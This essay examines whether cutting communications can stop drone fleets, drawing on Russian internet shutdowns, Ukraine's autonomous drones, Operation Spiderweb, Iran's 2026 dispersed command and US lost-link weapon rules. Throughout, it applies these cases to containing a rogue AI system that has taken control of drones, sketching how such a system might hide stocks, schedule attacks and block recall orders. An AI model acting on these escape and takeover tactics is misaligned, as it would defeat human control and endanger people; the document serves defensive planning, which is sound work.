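Drones are no longer the only stated reason for the shutdowns. *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the government restricted mobile internet in central Moscow in late October during two international summits. Voice calls, Wi-Fi and approved websites were to remain available.

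### What a drone gains from a mobile network

An attacker can use the defender's own mobile network to send live video from a drone to its pilot and commands back to the drone. The pilot can be thousands of kilometres away and needs no radio station near the target. The network can also help the drone work out its position, which is useful where jammers block GPS.

Russia has tried to take these advantages away from drones without disconnecting everyone else. Kolomychenko describes a rule that blocks data on a foreign SIM card for 24 hours after it first connects to a Russian network. The authorities later extended the rule to Russian SIM cards used abroad. A drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour can cross 1,000 kilometres in under seven hours, so it would reach most targets long before its card began to work. The government has also passed a law creating a register of device numbers, which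 would let operators refuse unlisted devices.

Both measures depend on the hostile machine being new to the network. If the hundred drones from the earlier examples defected, they would already have domestic SIM cards and be on the register, and their Starlink terminals would already be on the whitelist.

### Whether the cuts stop drones

Some Russians involved in drone defence say the cuts work. A regional official called them "fairly effective" in The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June*. Sergei Tovkach, who runs a Russian drone company, told the same outlet that drones had "stopped hitting their targets" and that Russia should have acted a year earlier, when the first internet-controlled drones arrived.

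The available counts do not support Tovkach's claim. Oko Hora, a Ukrainian project that analyses public sources, recorded 23 successful drone strikes on Russia in March 2025, 11 in April and 21 in May. Military reports listed at least 15 more in the first 18 days of June, a rate of about 25 a month. But the cuts had barely begun in May, so these figures are a weak test of it.

Klimarev thinks officials fooled themselves by crediting the internet cuts when no drone came, although perhaps none had been on its way. The Insider's analysis found that of 200 cuts between 1 May and 18 June, only 78 coincided with drone attacks, and 26 regions lost mobile internet without any reported drone activity. These figures make the absence of an attack after a cut poor evidence that the cut prevented one. They don't prove that the cuts were useless, since officials may have acted on warnings about drones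 that went elsewhere.

Other sceptics argue that many drones don't need the network. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian aviation expert, told The Insider that Ukraine's long-range drones do not rely on mobile internet. RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026) quotes Bob Tollast, a land warfare expert at the British defence institute, calling the shutdowns "quite a desperate tactic". He said that many Ukrainian drones have several ways to navigate, and that Russia has to black out large areas to keep drones off a civilian network.

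The cyberlawyer Sarkis Darbinyan takes a position in between. *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites him as saying that the cuts reduce attacks to some extent but are "not a panacea", and that the number of attacks has grown despite them. This growth doesn't settle the dispute either, because Ukraine may have launched more drones. None of these accounts compares the share of drones that reached their targets with and without mobile data, in similar places and against similar defences, which would be a fair test.

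The cuts probably stop some drones, namely those that need a mobile link until the end of the flight and have no backup. The disagreement is about how many drones fit that description, and Ukraine can reduce the number by changing its equipment.

### What the shutdowns cost

Top10VPN estimates that Russia's internet restrictions cost its economy $11.9 billion in 2025, more than half of the worldwide total. This includes $3.73 billion from a separate measure, unrelated to drones, that let only the first 16 kilobytes of many foreign web pages load. That leaves at most $8.2 billion for the mobile shutdowns, a figure that comes from an economic model, not from companies' accounts. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025) puts the loss to regional economies at up to 750 million roubles (€8.2 million) an hour.

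Some of the damage was hard to foresee. Russian shops have to check milk, water and medicines against a national tracking system before selling them. When mobile internet went down, shops that depended on it could not sell these goods even for cash, and The Insider reports that many small pharmacies closed. State bodies have gone back to landline telephones. The head of the telephone company Rostelecom advised people to keep one at home "like a fire extinguisher", and state bodies' purchases tripled in the first eight months of 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026).

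The cuts also block warnings about the drones. In 2025 an attack on a factory in Izhevsk killed three people and injured 35. Local media reported that no siren had sounded, and the mobile shutdown kept residents from seeing warnings on Telegram. Even the emergency ministry's app may fail during a cut. It is on the whitelist, but Darbinyan told Antoniuk that its notifications pass through Google servers that are not whitelisted.

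### What a drone can do without a link

A drone that loses its link may still be able to follow a planned route, recognise the terrain below it, and keep a chosen target in view. The most detailed public account of these abilities is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank, from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers.

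A planned route is a list of points on a map. Routes for Ukrainian long-range drones usually have more than 1,000 points, because planners steer the drones around Russian air defences. A drone has to track its position to follow the route. If jamming blocks GPS, it can estimate its position from its speed and direction, but the errors add up. An error of 2 per cent would put the drone 2 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres.

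Terrain recognition corrects this error without any outside signal. The drone carries satellite images of the land along its route, and its computer compares them with the camera's view. If the computer finds a matching river bend, for instance, it can calculate the drone's position and steer it back on course. Fog, snow and darkness make this harder with ordinary cameras.

Software on a drone can hold a target for roughly the last kilometre of the flight. The pilot finds a truck on the video screen and marks it. The software then follows the truck from one image to the next and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses contact. Bondar found that drones could recognise targets from about 1 kilometre away in combat, and from up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. The small jammers that protect Russian vehicles reach only 200 to 300 metres, so the software can take over before the drone enters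 the jammed zone.

This explains why jamming near the target has become much less effective. Cutting communications over a wider area can still work if it happens before the pilot has marked a target.

Long-range drones also still depended partly on a communications link. The Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route alone, but an operator mostly steered the final approach. One operator described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the drone stayed in contact over that distance, so Russian mobile networks may have carried part of the traffic. Khrapchynskyi's statement that long-range drones don't rely on mobile internet is therefore hard to check.

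### Where the 70 to 80 per cent figure comes from

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an attacker would need nearly seven drones on average per successful strike without the technology, and between one and two with it. Soldiers and manufacturers gave similar figures of one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

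The percentages come from interviews, not from a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. Bondar writes that several people in different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. However, some of those interviewed sell the technology, and units may save their best drones for the missions most likely to succeed.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. CSIS elsewhere gives a success rate of 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots flying without the software. Measured against that rate, the improvement is 1.4 to 2.7 times. The technology therefore seems to help weak pilots most, which may be its main value to an army that has to train thousands of pilots.

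An attack counted as a success also may not destroy the vehicle. Ukrainian operators expect the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", so a tank might take a hit on its thick armour and survive. Most importantly for a communications cut, the figures cover attacks on targets that a person had already chosen. They don't measure how well a drone would do if it lost contact before anyone had picked a target, or whether it would pick the right one.

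These drones were also rare at the time. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones it made that year.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers at airbases as far away as Siberia. Agents had smuggled small drones into Russia and moved them close to the bases by truck. The raid used mobile networks, planned routes and perhaps AI, so it is a real case for examining what cutting communications could have prevented.

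The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* says that some drones lost their signal and switched to a planned route using AI. It also claims the raid hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by a defence intelligence company, matched video of the attack with satellite images and found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, a total of 22 at most, though the images may not show all the damage.

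Butterworth-Hayes, in *Operation Spiderweb*, called the raid "relatively low-tech" and said that pilots controlled the drones through Russia's own mobile network, with no AI-coordinated swarm or autonomous flight control. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* also describes remote control over mobile networks. It says AI probably helped with stability and aiming, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike.

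Unlike all of them, Klimarev told The Insider that Ukraine did not guide the drones over mobile networks, because military airfields have hardly any mobile service. But Janes examined released footage of the control screens and found software that can send data over a mobile network. This finding is stronger evidence than a general remark about coverage, particularly since the drones took off outside the bases.

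The SBU and Butterworth-Hayes probably describe different parts of the same raid. Pilots could have flown most of the drones while a few lost contact and continued alone. The control footage supports this, because it shows a planned flight to set points, and Janes thinks the pilots then took over to guide the drones onto particular aircraft. The flat denial of any autonomous flight is therefore too strong. But the SBU did not say how many drones lost their signal or which aircraft those drones hit, and it had reason to advertise its technology and to worry Russia. Its statement is plausible for a few drones but is no evidence that AI carried out the raid.

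People had also chosen the targets beforehand. Vasyl Maliuk, then the head of the SBU, said that each operator received a particular target aircraft and a model of the terrain around it, according to UNN. Vialko also reports in *Operation Spiderweb* that operators received specific targets. A drone that lost its link therefore only had to continue towards a large aircraft parked in a known place.

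Russia might have saved some of the bombers by cutting mobile data around the bases during the attack. Pilots relying on that network would have lost their video, and drones without a fallback would probably have missed. Drones with a fallback might still have reached aircraft that had not moved. Maliuk also said the drones had several types of communication, so the mobile network may not have been their only link. Russia stepped up its shutdowns a few days after the raid.

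### Finishing an attack, choosing a target and cooperating

Reports about "AI drones" often mix up three abilities that a communications cut affects very differently. A drone may be able to finish an attack on a target that someone has already chosen, or to find and choose a new target itself. Several drones may also be able to divide work among themselves over short-range radio.

Drones that can finish an attack without a link have become much more common since Spiderweb. In June 2025 neither side was using AI drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. A year later, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s newest drones don’t need Starlink* reported that a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones could lock onto a target without a live connection. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes,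 says Defense Ministry* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry credited AI with helping drones operate more than 50 kilometres behind the front, where Russia often jams or falsifies navigation signals.

The same technology makes jammers a poor investment. Russia has deployed a system along its supply routes that costs an estimated $1.5 million and could block Starlink over about 20 square kilometres. It has no effect on a drone that has already locked on. Its transmissions are also so strong that Ukrainian forces can easily find it, and one regiment hit two of these systems.

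Some drones can now also find targets. Euromaidan Press reports that the American-designed Hornet can spot and home in on targets by itself, with its human operator only approving them. This is a big change from Bondar's findings, which mostly date from 2024, when such systems did not typically find, select and attack targets without a person.

The approval still needs a link, though a short "yes" can get through on a connection too weak for live video. Approval is a rule about how soldiers use the drone, so it would not restrain an AI system that had defected and could change the software. Cutting the link might then leave the drone able to choose targets while removing the last chance for a human to reject them.

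Even so, links still matter. Kuragina (2026) writes in *Tethered to Starlink* that satellite communications let Ukrainian drones hit moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. When service became unreliable in November, President Zelensky reported significant disruption along the entire front line, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Starshield Speed Limited Again* (2026). Ukraine would have had less reason to complain if most of its drones could operate without a connection. Euromaidan Press' headline fits Ukraine's most advanced drones better than its fleet as a whole.

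A drone without a link has more trouble finding a moving target, such as a truck, than a fixed one, such as a bridge or a refinery. The drone can lock onto the truck once it is in view. But if the truck left the road half an hour ago, someone has to tell the drone where to look next, or the drone has to search a large area and distinguish the truck from civilian traffic.

Cooperation is the least developed of the three abilities in the public evidence. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces had tried drone swarms only in small experiments and had not fielded drones that communicate, decide and adapt together. That account is nearly two years old, and companies may have made progress since then. Drones in the mesh networks that Russia was using in early 2026 could pass messages along, but in the reported cases they were relaying a pilot's video and commands, which is much easier than dividing up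 targets. If drones did learn to cooperate, defenders would have to jam their short-range radios to break up the fleet, and any drones able to choose targets could still attack alone.

### How long a cut-off fleet stays dangerous

Small electric drones can't fly for long, so human forces could cut the links and wait for those already in the air to run out of battery. Waiting would not work against drones still on the ground.

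Suppose each of the hundred drones can fly for 25 minutes at 100 kilometres per hour and carries one warhead, which destroys the drone when it attacks. When communications are cut, 40 drones are in the air and 60 are fully charged at the depot. Ten of the flying drones have just locked onto a target. The defenders have also cut the depot's electricity and blocked the road to it, so no new batteries, warheads or drones can arrive.

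| What the drones and depot can do after the cut | Most attacks possible | Time until the last attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drones finish attacks already chosen; depot launches nothing | 10 | About a minute |
| Drones choose new targets; depot launches nothing | 40 | 25 minutes |
| Drones choose new targets; depot launches the rest within 10 minutes | 100 | 35 minutes |
| Drones choose new targets; depot launches five a day, starting the next day | 100 | 12 days |

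Based on the CSIS figures, seven or eight of the first ten attacks would probably succeed. The figures don't apply to the other rows, because those drones would have to find their own targets.

Flight time limits how far each drone can go, about 42 kilometres here, but not how long the fleet stays dangerous. In the last row, the depot follows a standing order to spread its launches over 12 days, and no drone needs to receive a message after take-off. The number of warheads limits the fleet to 100 attacks, even if the depot kept its electricity and drones that found nothing could return to recharge.

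Charged drones can also wait much longer than 12 days if they have a small source of power. In the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, Maliuk explained that the shelters hidden in Russia had their own power supply to keep the drones fully charged even if the raid took place in winter. A rogue AI system that hid drones this way before the cut could program them to attack on a set date.

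Human forces would therefore spend most of the first half hour after a cut sheltering from the drones in the air. After that, their most urgent task would be to find the depot and any hidden stocks. The cut could help by preventing the AI system from changing the launch times or warning the depot of a raid.

### Robots and ships that can wait

A flying drone uses up its battery by staying in the air, but a ground robot can save energy by stopping. Suppose a robot carries 2 kilowatt-hours of energy and uses 1,000 watts when driving but only 10 watts when parked with its sensors on. It can drive for two hours. If it drives for one hour and then stops, it can watch a road for another 100 hours, about four days. If it switches off most of its sensors and wakes once an hour, it could last for weeks.

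A robot with a machine gun can also attack more than once, unlike a one-way drone. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. Some of the robots carried machine guns and others cleared mines, and the surviving machines returned behind Ukrainian lines.

An uncrewed ship could wait even longer, because it can drift with its engine off and has room for far more fuel than a small drone. But it may drift away from the place it is supposed to watch, so it has to correct its position from time to time.

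So far, though, the machines that can wait longest have been among the least able to act alone. People steered all the robots at Lyptsi remotely, so cutting the robots' links would have stopped the attack. Bondar found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to put autonomous navigation into ground robots, and that sea and undersea vehicles posed similar difficulties. A ground robot has to get past ditches, mud, rubble and trees that a drone flies over.

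A robot that only has to guard a place can avoid most of these difficulties. If one of the defecting machines were already parked at the depot gate, it would not need to navigate. It would need to recognise an approaching vehicle and have an instruction to fire. Even after it had been silent for three days, the defenders could not assume it was harmless.

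## Iran's armed units, March 2026: fighting on earlier orders

Iran's missile and drone crews are the clearest recent case of armed units that kept fighting while largely out of contact with their leaders. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli airstrikes killed Iran's supreme leader and several top commanders. Iranian units began firing at targets across the Middle East within hours and continued for more than five weeks. Iran's foreign minister said the units were acting on instructions received in advance. The units consisted of people rather than AI systems, and it is uncertain how much contact they had lost.

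### The mosaic defence

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force of about 150,000 that is separate from Iran's regular army, controls the country's ballistic missiles and much of its stock of attack drones. In 2005 its strategy centre, under Mohammad Ali Jafari, formalised a plan called the mosaic defence, as Shuker and Milburn (2026) recount in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*. Iranian planners had studied American wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026). Early strikes on the leaders of highly centralised governments had often shifted those wars in America's favour within weeks. Jafari's plan spread command widely so that no single strike could stop the whole force.

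The Guards reorganised around 2009. Each of Iran's 31 provinces now has its own Guards headquarters, chain of command, intelligence and weapons stockpile, and can call on the Basij, a volunteer militia, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*.

*Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) explains that the plan's main purpose was to defeat a land invasion. A provincial commander can see an invading army for himself. But when he fires missiles at a base hundreds of kilometres away, he can't tell whether the base is still in use or whether the next province has just fired at it.

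Iran made little use of the plan in its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. Israeli strikes killed senior commanders early on, their posts stood vacant, and Iran's salvos became less coordinated as the war went on. By the start of the 2026 war, the Guards had prepared for such losses by naming successors up to three ranks down, according to L'Orient-Le Jour's *Revolutionary Guard in command during war adopts a stricter stance*. They had also given mid-ranking officers the power to attack neighbouring states, according to a Reuters report in Aaj News' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* (2026).

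### The first week

The dead included the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the commander of the Guards, the chief of the armed forces' general staff and the defence minister, according to the Middle East Institute. That day, Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones towards the United Arab Emirates alone, and attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. By the fourth day it had launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in all, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

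On 1 March, drones struck the port of Duqm in Oman. The Jerusalem Post reported that one hit foreign workers' housing and injured one person, and that debris from another fell near fuel tanks. Oman was an odd target for Iran because it had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera the same day that the attack "was not our choice". He said Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance.

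Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both attacks.

### Whether the units had really lost contact

Araghchi had an obvious reason to blame isolated units, because Iran's neighbours were furious. Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) pointed out that his comments could serve as an excuse. In the same interview, he said the leadership had already told the armed forces to choose targets carefully, so at least some messages must have got through. About a week later, he told PBS that Iran had warned the whole region before the war that it would attack American bases and facilities there.

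On 7 March, President Masoud Pezeshkian went further than Araghchi. He apologised to the neighbouring countries and said the armed forces had acted on their own initiative after losing their commanders. Mardo Soghom doubted this in *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (Middle East Forum, 2026) because the first day's attacks were too large and too well timed to have come from disorganised units.

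Soghom's objection is strong against Pezeshkian's account but weak against Araghchi's. Units that already have a list of targets and an order to attack once the bombing starts can strike four countries within hours without speaking to one another. The first day therefore can't show whether contact had survived. The later weeks are a better test because targets change and old instructions become outdated.

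*Iran's Fractured Leadership is Struggling to Coordinate, Officials Say* (Bergman, Goldman and Barnes, 2026) reports that by late March Iran's surviving leaders could not meet in person and were reluctant to talk by phone, because they feared that the United States or Israel would intercept the call and bomb them. Some links therefore still worked but were dangerous to use. Regional commands had to organise counterattacks without coordinating with one another. The article relies on officials familiar with American and Western intelligence, who had some interest in presenting the air campaign as a success. Israeli officials were more guarded and told Ynet that Iran's command structure was shaken but not broken.

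In August the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordered the armed forces to finish merging two of their top headquarters. Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026) judged that the aim was probably to speed up wartime decisions and improve coordination between the Guards and the regular army. This suggests that decisions had been slow and coordination poor in the spring. However, the same report repeats a claim from opposition media that Pezeshkian had privately blamed two of the most senior commanders for "unilaterally" escalating the attacks on Gulf states. If he did, his public claim that units were acting without leaders was at least partly an excuse.

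Oman is harder to judge. The American navy has had access to Duqm since a 2019 agreement, according to an analyst quoted by Iran International. A unit with a general instruction to attack American bases in the region could have counted Duqm as a target, because such an instruction can easily omit the exception a foreign minister would have wanted for the country that was mediating. But Iran claimed an attack on Duqm later in 2026, so its leaders did not always oppose attacking the port.

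Araghchi's statement was probably half true. Contact was limited and slow but had not stopped, and attacking the Gulf states was Iran's policy. The strike on Duqm may well have been a mistake that a working chain of command would have prevented.

### Launch rates and the size of salvos

Iran's fire fell steeply at first. The US military's regional command said on 5 March that missile launches had dropped by 90 per cent and drone launches by 84 per cent in five days, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran’s military capabilities questioned as drone and missile numbers decline* (2026). After that the decline largely stopped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at the end of March that Iran had averaged 30 strikes a day for three weeks. The Express Tribune (2026) cites the Turkish news agency Anadolu's count of 6,770 missiles and drones. If that count is comparable with the American one,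 roughly 60 per cent of the launches came after the fourth day.

The early drop in launches is poor evidence that the units had lost coordination, because it has other possible causes. CSIS thought a breakdown in command might have contributed, but Israel also reported disabling 70 per cent of Iran's missile launchers by the 16th day, and Iran may have been rationing what it had left.

Salvo size is more informative because missiles, like the hundred drones, are easier to stop when they arrive in small groups than when they arrive all at once. Former American officials told Bergman and colleagues that Iran had been unable to launch larger barrages. Ynet reported in the third week of March that launches were rising but each barrage was still fairly small. *Middle East Overview* (2026), from ACLED, a group that records political violence, found that defenders in the Gulf intercepted 46 per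 cent of Iranian strikes in the first week and over 70 per cent in the fifth, which ACLED attributes to fewer attacks and more predictable targets. The shortage of launchers would also have kept salvos small, so it is unclear how much of the change came from lost coordination.

Units in different provinces could have fired together without communicating if they had agreed beforehand to launch at noon every day. But American and Israeli pilots would then have learned when to look for launchers, and units in one province could not have known how many launchers the other provinces still had.

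### What the choice of targets suggests

The choice of targets suggests more central control than the small salvos do. ACLED found that attacks on Gulf energy sites peaked at the start of the war and again after Israel bombed refineries in Tehran on 7 March and the South Pars gas field on 18 March. The attacks fell when President Trump announced that negotiations were under way. After Israel struck Iranian steel plants, Iran attacked aluminium factories in Bahrain and the Emirates.

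Prior instructions could explain part of this pattern. A commander could apply a rule such as "if they bomb our refineries, bomb theirs" just by following the news. It is much less likely that anyone had written a rule in advance for what to do when Trump spoke of negotiations, so somebody was probably adjusting the campaign every few days. The Stimson Center's *Iran Isn't Flailing, It's Executing a Coercive Risk Strategy* argues that the Gulf strikes were a deliberate attempt to make the war more damaging for everyone. Oman was the least targeted Gulf country, so the units either learned to spare it or never meant to attack it much.

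Iran's central command therefore seems to have kept some influence over what its units attacked from week to week, but much less over when they fired. One short message can order units to attack a new kind of target, and it still works if it arrives a day late, but units that want to fire together must exchange messages within minutes.

Iran's allies abroad had even fewer means of coordinating. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* cites a source close to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, who said the allied groups had no central command room, only a "shared understanding" of the risks. Hezbollah entered the war on 2 March, but Yemen's Houthis did not make their first attack until 28 March. The Houthis may have had good reasons to wait, but the gap of almost four weeks is a reason not to assume that units with a shared outlook and enemy will act together without messages.

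### Two orders to stop firing

Iran's leaders twice announced that their forces should hold fire, with very different results.

The first order came on 7 March, when Pezeshkian said that the council governing Iran had told the armed forces not to attack neighbouring countries unless attacks came from those countries. That afternoon, Qatar and the Emirates reported intercepting more missiles, according to The Star's *Why did Iran's president apologise* (2026). Attacks on Saudi Arabia, which had been few, increased after the first week.

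Conflicting statements from the council explain this failure better than lost contact does. *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026) reported that another member of the same council promised on the same day that intense attacks would continue. The Guards had answered only to Khamenei, who was dead. A unit that heard both men could reasonably conclude that it had no order to stop.

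The second order accompanied a ceasefire with the United States, which Trump announced on the evening of 7 April, Washington time. About two hours later, state television read out the new supreme leader's order for all military units to stop firing, according to Iran International's *Iran’s supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026). The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reported that Iran had said word would take time to reach its units.

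Kuwait came under attack from 8 a.m. local time, roughly four hours after the broadcast, according to Arab News' *UAE, Kuwait face Iranian missile barrage hours after truce takes effect* (2026). About five hours after that, a drone reportedly struck a pumping station on Saudi Arabia's main east–west oil pipeline. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, advised Iran to "get the carrier pigeon to their troops out in remote locations", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’*. The United States had helped make those troops hard to reach. By its own count, it had hit more than 2,000 Iranian command and control sites, and it now needed Iran's leaders to reach their crews despite the damage.

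Some of the late fire may have been deliberate. ACLED describes the attacks on the morning of 8 April as a response to the bombing of an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan Island. If that is right, the crews who fired had heard about the bombing within hours and were not isolated.

The ceasefire order mostly worked within about a day. Morrison, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *이란 업데이트 특별 보고서, 2026년 4월 9일*, found no further exchange of fire between Iran and the United States or Israel by the afternoon of 9 April, although Bahrain had intercepted seven more drones and Kuwait had reported drones too.

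After another month of bombing, Iran's communications were probably no better in April than in early March. But this time the order came from the supreme leader, and nobody at the top publicly contradicted it. The bombing of Iran had also largely stopped, which gave crews a reason to believe the order and obey it. Recalling units therefore depends on whether they accept the sender's authority as well as on whether the message arrives.

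### How a cut blocks recall

A commander who cuts off an enemy's units also removes the enemy's means of calling them off. In March, Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) warned of an Iranian military acting on authority delegated in advance "with no one capable of recalling it". This proved too pessimistic, largely because a recall order is short and can go to everyone at once. Iran could put it on television without knowing where its crews were or receiving a reply from them.

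Recall after a defection would be harder. Suppose human forces have jammed the radios of the hundred drones, and engineers then regain control of the AI system that had been directing them. To land the drones, they can pause the jamming and broadcast an order, which is an advantage of jamming over cutting a cable that takes weeks to repair. But drones with their receivers switched off will not receive the order. The others will follow it only if their software accepts the sender, and the AI system may have changed the codes used to verify who is in charge. It may also have instructed the drones to treat any order to land as fake.

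The same difficulty would arise if humans forced a rogue AI system to surrender or struck a bargain with it. The system could agree to stop the attack but be unable to tell its drones. Bergman and colleagues describe a similar problem in Iran, where the damage to the government made it harder to negotiate an end to the war. Whoever orders a cut should therefore keep one channel that can be reopened to recall the drones.

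### Where machines would differ

Some of the pressure on Iran's units would have no effect on machines. The Institute for the Study of War assessed that strikes had created "pervasive fear" in missile units, leaving them unwilling or unable to attack, according to a text reposted by the blog The Weaker Party (2026). Trump offered immunity to Iranian troops who laid down their weapons. Drones don't fear death, get hungry or desert. Fear probably accounts for some of the fall in Iran's fire, so a cut-off force of machines with the same weapons might have kept firing at a higher rate.

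Machines might also be easier to recall than people, provided the order reached the machines and they accepted it. People can receive an order and still refuse it. When Araghchi announced in April that the Strait of Hormuz would reopen, the Guards refused to carry it out, according to Axios' *Trump gives Iran days to end power struggle, return to peace talks* (2026).

Iran's leaders avoided the telephone because a call could reveal their location. A drone or depot that transmits by radio also reveals its position, so an AI system might keep its units silent even where the link still worked. Human forces could then disrupt its coordination without jamming every channel, as long as they could quickly attack whatever transmitted.

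Power and repair are the machines' weak points. American and Israeli aircraft kept Iranian crews from digging out buried launchers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, April 16, 2026* (2026) describes the missile force rebuilding its units once the ceasefire began. People with shovels and trucks can do much of that work without outside help. An AI-operated unit would need robots that can clear rubble, change a damaged rotor and refuel a generator, or people willing to do it. Copying the mosaic defence would mean dividing the hundred drones among several depots, each with its own electricity, warheads and spare parts, because one successful raid on a shared depot could end resupply for all of them.

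Drones running the same software would be more alike than Iran's provincial units were. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that disciplined, elite units would stay in the fight while less experienced ones fell into confusion. The drones would all start out equally capable but share the same faults, so if human forces found a way to confuse their navigation, it would probably work on every group. Starlink's engineers could send terminals in Iran an update to get around the jamming. A drone that had lost its link could not receive an update, and would keep making the same mistake unless its own computer could work out a solution.

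## What weapons are required to do when contact is lost

Iran's crews could decide for themselves what to do when they lost contact with headquarters, but a machine follows a rule its designers wrote beforehand. The effect of cutting its communications depends heavily on that rule. Armies expect enemies to jam their weapons, so they have good reason to choose rules that keep a weapon fighting without contact. Cutting a rogue force's links is least likely to stop it under those rules.

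### The designer's choices

An aircraft that loses its link can return to base. This saves the aircraft, and the flight home often takes it out of the jammed area. But it has to know where it is, and an enemy who falsifies GPS signals can send it off course.

Loitering, or circling in place, suits short interruptions. The aircraft stays where its operator and air traffic controllers expect it, but it burns fuel. Designers often combine the two, so that an aircraft circles for a few minutes and then goes home. Landing at once limits how far a machine can stray. It works for a small drone over a field but not for a heavy one over a town, and the enemy may pick up whatever lands. Self-destruction keeps the machine out of enemy hands, but the pieces fall on anyone below, and the army loses a drone with every radio fault.

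A weapon that loses contact can also finish the task it has begun. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link, although operators mostly flew them until the final dive. The argument for this rule, as for the Ukrainian drones that finish attacks alone, is that a person has already chosen the target.

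The most permissive rule lets a weapon keep pursuing a general goal and look for new targets after it loses contact. This preserves the most fighting power under jamming but carries the most risk, because nobody can correct a mistake. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, works this way. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that no army has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal and work out everything else alone, though it calls the V2U the closest so far. Most drones today have no useful fallback, and without a link they crash or drift off course.

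Suppose the defenders jam the hundred drones while 40 are in the air, and the drones still follow their original rule for lost contact. If they land, the attack ends. If they circle, their batteries run out within 25 minutes. If they return, all 40 reach the depot intact, where the AI system can give them new orders through a cable. Returning best protects an army's equipment in an accident, but it would also protect the rogue force's equipment after a defection.

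Software can also fail to follow the rule when contact is lost. On 2 August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in southern Maryland. It was programmed to return to base, but instead it flew about 37 kilometres towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital before operators regained control from another ground station. No enemy or jamming was involved, and the Navy blamed a software fault.

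### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further human action, from semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* had a rule specifically for lost links. Designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed machines had to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, the weapon would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could still hit a truck its pilot had selected beforehand, but it could not choose and attack another target.

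That sentence is missing from the current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), but other parts of the text have some of the same effect. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The 2012 version never banned such drones completely, because it let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its ordinary rules. Both versions let the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

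The requirement is now less clear in practice. Under the 2012 version, a tester could cut a semi-autonomous drone's link and check its behaviour against a single sentence. The 2023 version has a more general rule that a weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version had a similar rule but mentioned only the time limit.

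This rule takes effect when a weapon reaches its limits, which may be long after it loses contact. Suppose a commander allows an approved autonomous drone to attack tanks inside a certain valley for one hour, and its link fails after five minutes. The drone may continue for another 55 minutes, but must then stop because it can't receive an extension without the link.

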